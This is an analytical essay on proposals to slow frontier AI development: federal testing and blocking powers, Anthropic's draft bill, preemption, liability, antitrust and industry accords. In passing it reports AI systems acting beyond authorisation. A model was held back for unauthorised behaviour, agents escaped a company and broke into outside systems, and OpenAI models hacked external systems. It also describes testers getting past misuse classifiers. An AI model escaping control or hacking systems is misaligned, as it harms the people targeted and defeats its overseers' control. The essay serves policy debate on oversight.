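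The same is true of releases. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was worried about what the model might do by itself, whereas Anthropic's release pause concerns what people might do with its models. The two companies were correcting different faults, so neither delay is evidence that the other company has dealt with its own fault.

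### How far Anthropic has bound itself

Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments and writes only that Anthropic hopes "to formalize" them over time. The three delays are one-time actions. Anthropic cannot recover the weeks it has already given up, but it has not promised to delay the model after next, or to pause releases again if its classifiers fall behind a second time. The staff who changed teams did so "indefinitely", meaning that they have no return date, but Anthropic has not promised that the change is permanent.

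Anthropic is also the only judge of whether it has met its own conditions. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh its mission against its shareholders' profits. They may therefore legally choose a costly delay, but they are not obliged to. If a competitor were about to overtake the company in January, Anthropic would be strongly tempted to decide that it had met its conditions.

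Two fairly easy changes would make the pretraining delay much more binding. Anthropic could publish the standard it intends to meet, leaving out details that would help a thief, before deciding whether it has met that standard. It could then let METR, whose risk assessments it cannot veto, report whether Anthropic met the standard. Amodei could still start the run against METR's advice, but he would have to do so publicly.

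## The proposed federal law

Anthropic's delays don't bind other companies, so Amodei wants Congress to impose similar discipline on every frontier developer. Three of his five principles form a single procedure. The company would assess a new frontier model's risks when training begins and again when internal use begins. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security matters. A model that crosses a capability threshold would need correspondingly better safeguards.

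The government could block the training, internal deployment or release of a model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", as Stanton quotes the November essay. Amodei wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with independent evaluators, regulators or both.

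### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a company plans to start pretraining a model in March. Nobody can test the model yet, so the first assessment is a forecast based on the planned computing power, the previous model's results and small trial runs. Say the previous model could almost guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company expects the new one to succeed. The weights would then be worth stealing as soon as they exist. The agency reads the forecast, objects to weak security on the computing cluster, and lets training begin in April, after the company has fixed the security.

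In August the company wants its engineers to start using the model, which requires a second assessment. Licensed testers, who now have a model to examine, find that it can break into well-defended networks, which puts it past a capability threshold. They also find that the company's monitoring is too weak for a model with that ability. The company restricts the model to a small group until the monitoring improves. Meanwhile the legal waiting period keeps the model out of capabilities research, and embedded evaluators can check that staff respect the restrictions.

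The company asks to release the model in November. The testers try to extract instructions for the pathogen, and they get past the misuse classifiers several times. The agency blocks the release and lists what the company has to fix. The company improves its classifiers, passes a second round of tests and releases the model in January.

Amodei's outline includes the powers in this scenario but few of the details, such as how long testers have and what happens if they run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different framework, from June, on this point. That framework would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate models before release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on whether the agency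 had enough staff.

The agency's workload could be heavy. If five companies each trained three frontier models a year, and each model needed separate reviews before training, internal use and release, the agency would face 45 reviews a year. If each review took eleven weeks, as METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic did, nine or ten would be under way at any time. Amodei would allow either government or private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

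The two systems also differ when the agency is slow to decide. Delay holds up a model under a licensing system, which requires the agency's approval first, but not under a blocking power, which lets the model go ahead unless the agency acts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the regulation he wants with that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which is a licensing system because the agency has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. His June and November proposals are closer to a blocking power with compulsory tests, which is weaker than the analogy suggests.

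### Who is covered, and what the outline leaves open

The law would apply to companies at or near the frontier, but Amodei's outline leaves Congress to decide where the frontier begins. It also doesn't specify which agency would be in charge, how sure that agency would have to be before blocking a model, or what the penalties would be for breaking the rules. Two documents from the summer suggest possible answers. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed *Advanced AI Framework* alongside Amodei's June essay. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) in July.

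| Open question in November | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Those training models with more than 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies with larger revenues and spending |
| Which agency? | Unnamed | Commerce Department |
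| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who has to prove it? | Left open | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Penalties | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The operation counts measure how much computation training uses. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116. Such a threshold is crude, but a law that applies from the start of training needs one, because a company knows how much computation it plans to use long before anyone can measure what the model can do.

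Computing power becomes a worse guide to a model's danger over time, as better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less of it. Anthropic's framework suggests moving to a threshold based on capability for this reason. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Commerce Department raise its computing threshold but not lower it, though the threshold would need to fall to cover small models if they become dangerous.

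The bill has a second gap, which is a particular problem for rules about internal use. To count as a "large" developer, a company must both spend at least $1 billion on AI and have more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on superintelligence and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit, although the government could still issue an emergency order against it. Congress should copy the test in Anthropic's version, which requires either revenue or research spending and so would cover such a laboratory.

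A penalty tied to revenue, or a power to stop the work, would be a more convincing deterrent than an earlier bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged that minimum high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but this is doubtful. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might treat $1 million as a cost of doing business, particularly if it believed it was weeks from a decisive lead.

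### How much risk is unacceptable?

"Unacceptable risk" is the phrase on which Amodei's blocking power depends, and two readings of it lead to very different laws. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for independent assessors is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If *B* is the value of the benefits, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, the model passes when

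*B* > *pH*.

This test can allow a high risk of catastrophe when the benefits are large. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to the economy and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass with a 9% chance of catastrophe, because the expected harm would be only $90 billion. Aviation regulators aim to limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. If Amodei means his aviation analogy seriously, he needs a limit on *p* itself, however great the benefits.

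Under the other reading, the test is whether the danger is imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses this test for emergency orders, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 more days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

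The process is well designed, because the government can act fast and has to justify its action soon afterwards. The test is harder to defend. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe and a three-month block would cost $3 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so blocking is clearly worthwhile if three months is long enough to fix the fault. Yet a judge might well find that a harm with a 2% chance of happening isn't imminent. Amodei's vaguer phrase at least leaves room for a regulator to act on small chances of enormous harm, though a statute would have to specify how small.

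### Capability thresholds

The fifth principle would moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". Anthropic already uses thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a law that used thresholds would need the same components: a test for whether a model has a dangerous ability, a list of safeguards for models that have it, and a way to check whether the safeguards work.

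Dangerous abilities are the easiest of these to test. Experts can measure whether a model helps novices with a simulated laboratory task or breaks into a practice network. They can also test safeguards against misuse by attacking the classifiers and counting how often the attacks succeed. No comparable test exists for loss of control, so a threshold for that risk would stop every company that reached it, unless the agency accepted weak evidence, in which case it would stop none.

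Writing the thresholds into the statute would be a mistake. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei says from experience that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, it is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks were never on the list. Congress can't revise a statute within weeks, as a company can its own policy, so the agency would need authority to set and change the thresholds, subject to the limits on arbitrary decisions that Amodei wants.

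Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, so it would probably be among the first companies the law affected. A law with a similar threshold might have required the company to show an agency better safeguards before continuing, instead of setting its own conditions for restarting in January.

### From disclosure to control over training

In 2025 Amodei wanted much milder regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents, but gives nobody the power to block a model. Its central term, catastrophic risk, is defined in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Drafters in Congress later borrowed both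 numbers.

Amodei defends this approach as right for its time because legislators did not know what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have missed the real dangers, and disclosure would reveal them and help legislators design rules later. By June 2026 he thought that stage was over, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous frontier models could be in cyberattacks. He asked for mandatory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's deployment.

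The September essay added little to this because it did not say what a statute should contain. The November essay therefore builds more on the June proposals than on the September essay, and anyone who compares only the two pacing essays will overestimate how much of its legislative programme is new.

The proposed control over training and internal use goes beyond Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's framework, in which the powers to block models applied to deployment. The framework's remedies were fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. It did not propose letting the government stop a training run.

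Parts of the extension have precedents outside Amodei's own writing. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic's June framework proposed that risk reports include any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development and internal use, four months before Amodei asked for the same power. He adds a routine assessment at the start of every training run and every internal deployment, instead of a power that officials would use only in an emergency.

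The routine is worth having because it lets the agency follow a model from before pretraining. If the model becomes an imminent danger, the agency already knows what the model is, who can use it and how the company guards it, and doesn't have to work this out while the danger is growing.

### The October draft bill

Six weeks before the November essay, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its terms were much weaker than the essay's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework, which is only partly true.

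| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Qualified independent evaluators, with licensing as an option | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or third parties they license |
| What the government may block | Deployment | Release or use | Training, internal deployment and release |
| On what grounds | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Unacceptable risk to the public |
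| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court | The government, through an administrative process |
| State laws | Narrow override, and only after a strong federal law | Override of state laws on frontier safety | States mostly free to go further |

Part of the June framework was a set of options that legislators were invited to combine. It offered court enforcement as one way to restrain an agency and licensing as something to explore. Anthropic's October draft adopted court enforcement, the option that restrained the government most, and left out licensing, which would have restrained evaluators. The draft also required an agency to show that disaster was close before acting, whereas the June framework would have let it act because a company had skipped its evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator.

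Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains how hard that would be. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the bill did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

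Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition stops a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but an evaluator could still be lenient to win next year's contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had foreseen this problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Oddly, the draft leaves out this sensible remedy.

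Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on companies' security and with provisions for containment failures and automated research that improve on the FRONTIER Act. There is also an honourable reason to involve a court, since a government that can stop a company's training can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft was written by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. He quotes Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

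Fear that the government will abuse its power is a good reason for prompt judicial review, but a much weaker reason to make the government win a lawsuit before it can act, when the danger might be a model copying itself out of a data centre. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders let the government act before a judge rules, and they protect a company nearly as well as requiring a lawsuit first.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to Hashim, he also suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections. The November essay may be one of those proposals. Amodei now wants licensed testers, a wider ground for blocking and more freedom for states, all of which reverse the October draft. An administrative process seems to mean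 that an agency would decide first and a court would review the decision later.

That last reversal is the least certain. Amodei does not rule out requiring a court's involvement, and Congress could call almost any sequence of steps a well-defined process. He also leaves open whether companies may choose and pay their testers, and whether the drafted clause will keep "unacceptable" or return to "imminent". Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of its position than either essay, because lobbyists negotiate over text.

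### State laws

Congress has been divided since 2025 over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. That year, some legislators tried to block state regulation of AI without passing any federal rules in its place. Amodei publicly opposed that attempt. In November he wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a "floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him, with states free to go further "in most areas".

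The October draft was much closer to a ceiling. It would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are now.

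Overriding state laws is easier to justify when the federal law is strong and can adapt. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures the framework proposed. The October draft was neither strong nor adaptable. It did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so with state laws overridden, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, said that a law preempting state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

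Companies usually argue for one national rule on the grounds that fifty different ones would be expensive and contradictory. For frontier safety, this problem is small so far, because only a few states have such laws and only a handful of companies have to follow them. But a state might require a company to publish test results that a federal agency wanted kept secret because they would help someone build a weapon. Amodei's phrase "most areas" presumably allows federal law to override state law in cases like that, but he doesn't list the exceptions, and a broad one could largely prevent states from setting rules stricter than the federal minimum.

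Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei here and would let federal law override state law, if at all, only on the specific matters it covers. He sees more room for national rules on ordinary questions such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. The October draft did nearly the reverse, leaving child safety to the states and taking frontier safety away from them. Mowshowitz's division makes more sense while the federal rules are untested, because a state that sets a stricter safety standard for a frontier company protects people everywhere the company operates.

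### Liability

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". A company in the earlier example could pass every test, release its model in January and still lose a lawsuit in June if it had ignored a flaw that a careful developer would have fixed.

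This is close to how American courts already treat most products. Following a safety regulation usually counts as evidence of care but not as proof, because regulations set minimum standards and go out of date. Amodei's position on liability remains consistent with the June framework, which ruled out immunity, a safe harbour and a presumption in the company's favour.

He also rejects the opposite view, that liability alone would keep people safe. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives don't match the public's. As a made-up example, suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth it for the public but not for the shareholders. A court couldn't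 fix this afterwards, because the company wouldn't have enough money to pay for the damage, but rules that apply beforehand could require the precaution.

Amodei's wording also preserves another limit of negligence rules, which is that people who sue have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. This may be very difficult if the evidence is inside a model. Incident reports and published assessments would help them, so the first principle would make the liability system work better as well as inform regulators.

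### Anthropic's lobbying

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 helps explain the complaint about Anthropic's earlier lobbying and the spokesperson's reply that the company's position has changed. The bill would have required developers of very large models to have safety protocols before training began. Anthropic first wrote to legislators asking them to narrow enforcement before any harm occurred and rely more on liability afterwards. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote in a second letter that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill because he feared rules that would miss the real risks.

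Amodei now asks for a federal power to stop training before any harm has occurred, so the spokesperson's reply accurately describes where the company ended up. It explains the company's conduct less well, because Anthropic had already asked for stronger rules in June 2026 when it circulated the October draft. Its public and private positions therefore differed at the same time. Hashim reads the draft as business interests winning out over concern for safety, and notes that Anthropic promised revisions only after a leak.

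Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it can afford to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning the use of safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. National Review's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described Amodei as asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on his competitors, and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported a related complaint from Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who said the bill's compulsory audits and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk.

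The charge is weak for start-ups, since the thresholds in both June's framework and the FRONTIER Act exclude nearly all of them. It is stronger for a company that has just crossed a threshold. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company earning $500 million would spend 10% of its revenue on it, while one earning $50 billion would spend 0.1%. Public funding for evaluators would reduce the difference.

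Amodei's stance on liability also counts against the charge. He asks that compliance not be a defence in court, whereas a company that wanted rules for its own protection would ask for it to be one. The October draft fits the charge better, because it would have replaced several state laws with one federal law that would rarely have stopped anybody.

### Congress in December 2026

Other proposals for regulating frontier AI already existed when Amodei published his outline. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December.

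- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy in the House.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three.

All of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Opinion on that point changed quickly. In June, Obernolte and Trahan were proposing to suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and their July bill would still have overridden the main ones. By the time Amodei called for a federal floor, the leading bills either already had one or were about to add one.

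The MONITOR Act goes further than Amodei does on releases, because a model would need permission before release, whereas under his proposal it could be released unless it was blocked. Requiring permission would also prevent a dangerous model from being released just because the agency was too slow to block it, but it would let the agency delay harmless models.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

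Democrats will then control both chambers. They argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), and a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised to make AI a top priority. President Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto any such law and that a bipartisan deal was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

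Cohen's prediction rests on the administration's general hostility to regulation, which may be a poor guide here. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system in effect formalizes what the administration already does, so the president may find it awkward to veto the bill. If he vetoes it anyway, supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, and the law will depend on Republicans such as Maloy.

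## Other AI companies, the US government and China

Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can slow only itself, and the effect on the frontier depends on how far ahead it is. If the leading company delays its next model, the frontier is delayed by the length of that delay or of the company's lead over its closest rival, whichever is shorter. A six-week delay holds the frontier back six weeks if the company has a three-month lead, but only two weeks if it has a two-week lead, because the rival then catches up.

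In September, Amodei proposed an agreement among companies in democracies, together with talks with China. In November he called for a federal law instead of the agreement, still supported the talks, and asked for tighter export controls to protect the American lead.

### The replies in September

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis (a founder of Google DeepMind) and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all agreed within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry trains on, disagreed. Parekh writes that "Washington called it a hoax" after that.

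Even before he said yes, Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On 21 September his company, OpenAI, published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for common measurements, shared protocols for reporting incidents, and international standards led by the United States.

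Whether two companies that agree to slow down actually do so depends on how much each would gain by racing while the other holds back. Suppose each company scores 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If a company that races alone scores 2, each would rather slow down, provided it trusts the other to do the same, and evaluators inside both companies might create enough trust. If a company that races alone scores 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only a penalty will stop them.

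The executives spoke in September as if the score were 2. Jacob Coxon, who had pretrained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, evidently thought it was higher. When he left the industry four days before Amodei's essay, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The score probably also changes over time. A company that believes it is weeks away from full RSI has much more to gain by racing alone than it had a year earlier. Companies may therefore find their September promises hardest to keep just before full RSI, when those promises matter most.

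### Why companies can't simply agree

AI companies may break the law by agreeing to slow down together, even if they are sincere. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. Executives can go to prison, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back their best models for 90 days, customers would wait longer for a better product because two sellers had decided not to compete. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers over a similar agreement, accusing them of conspiring to delay the development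 of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

The carmakers had a bad motive, but even a good motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the dangers of competition itself, and the argument for pacing is uncomfortably similar.

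Antitrust law still allows AI companies to publish safety research, warn each other about attacks and develop common tests. Each can also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. They can lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because the courts protect joint petitions to government. Amodei and Altman could therefore jointly ask Congress for a 90-day wait, but agreeing to one between themselves would risk violating antitrust law.

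The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. That would not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing, so full protection has to come from Congress. A short exemption for agreements on pace, with an agency supervising them, might be easier to pass than Amodei's five principles and would be worth having as a stopgap.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

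President Trump and six executives signed the accord on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, and Amodei. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had supported the September essay.

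The text fills about a page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
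4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open later legislation. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that signed the accord and then ignored it might still be sued for misleading its customers or shareholders.

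The accord provides the common safety standards and outside evaluators Amodei asked for in September, but it doesn't give the evaluators employee-like access. It has no provisions on pace, so a company could set up all four layers and still train new models as fast as its chips allow.

Discussing a slowdown at the regular meetings would also be risky, because a president's approval doesn't suspend antitrust law. In the 1940 *Socony-Vacuum* case, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had coordinated their purchases with the knowledge of federal officials. It held that only Congress could have given them immunity.

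Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this as a claim that the job was done. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls would not have helped much, since the executives who ignored the warnings also ran the controls. A board committee that hears directly from an outside evaluator might have helped, so the fourth layer may be the most valuable.

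### The incident channel with China

The White House had announced the hotline four days earlier, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' short statements of the terms, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". They establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but the agreement does not promise any.

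A channel like this is useful in an emergency. If agents escaped from an American company, as several did that summer, and broke into Chinese banks, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, but the US government could make it only if the company had promptly reported the incident. This makes Amodei's proposed duty to disclose serious incidents more valuable.

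The channel does not slow AI development in either country. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons nine years after setting up their nuclear hotline in 1963, and Amodei's forecasts leave much less time than that.

Trump showed little interest in going further. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop under human control. A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Xi's remark committed him to nothing, so it is weak evidence that China would accept limits, but at least in public, the US was more reluctant than China that autumn.

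### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want AI to keep getting smarter, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold.

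Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. OpenAI thinks every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. It also wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

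Their limits work quite differently from Amodei's waiting period.

| | Waiting period | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How soon a model may help build the next | How capable a model may become |
| When it ends | After a fixed number of days | When the company shows sufficient safeguards |
| Effect of excellent safeguards | None; the company still waits | No delay |
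| Effect of poor safeguards | None; the company may proceed after the wait | The company may not go past the threshold |
| Who imposes it | Congress | AI companies, by agreement |

The limits are much closer to Amodei's fifth principle, which also makes progress depend on safeguards. Altman and Brockman go further in one respect, because they treat the final level of capability as a decision for society. Amodei's proposals regulate how AI advances but leave open how capable it should eventually become.

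Lotz cites a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. But Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. Under a shared limit like the one OpenAI describes, the people at any one company would have less say over whether humanity gives up authority to AI.

To set a limit, companies need a measure of capability, and OpenAI proposes perplexity. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports that Jakub Pachocki put the idea forward a week before the essay. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*₁ at the first position, *p*₂ at the second and so on, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

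(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), where *p*ₙ is the probability at the last position.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight equally likely options. Raising that probability to one quarter reduces the perplexity to 4, so lower is better.

Perplexity is useful to a regulator because it changes smoothly, developers can forecast it fairly well from small trial runs, and evaluators can measure it as soon as pretraining has produced a model. It also accounts for better training methods, which a threshold based on computing power misses. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for the metric, so Anthropic and OpenAI may already be close to agreeing on one.

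Perplexity has two serious weaknesses as a basis for limits. First, pretraining directly improves perplexity, but much of what makes an agent dangerous comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at breaking into networks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could stay under the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Second, perplexity is a poor measure of how a model compares with people. Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, when they could barely do any jobs. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a better test but harder to quantify.

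Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far. The proposal also conflicts with antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors on how good their products may become is a plain restraint of trade. It therefore needs an act of Congress even more than a waiting period does.

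### Does the American lead leave time to wait?

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain China, has to balance those worries against safety, and has a big enough lead to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this. Readers can at least compare the size of the lead with the forecasts that Lifland and Gould and Bostock made for a legal waiting period.

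| Milestone | Delay from the wait | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | 33% | 17% |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 58% to 83% | 29% to 42% |
| Superintelligence (60-day wait only) | 126 days | 69% | 35% |

If Chinese companies kept their present pace, American companies would still reach each milestone first after a 126-day delay, though only narrowly if their lead is six months. But Amodei says the lead is *rarely more than* 6 to 12 months, so it could be shorter. The same delay would use up a four-month lead.

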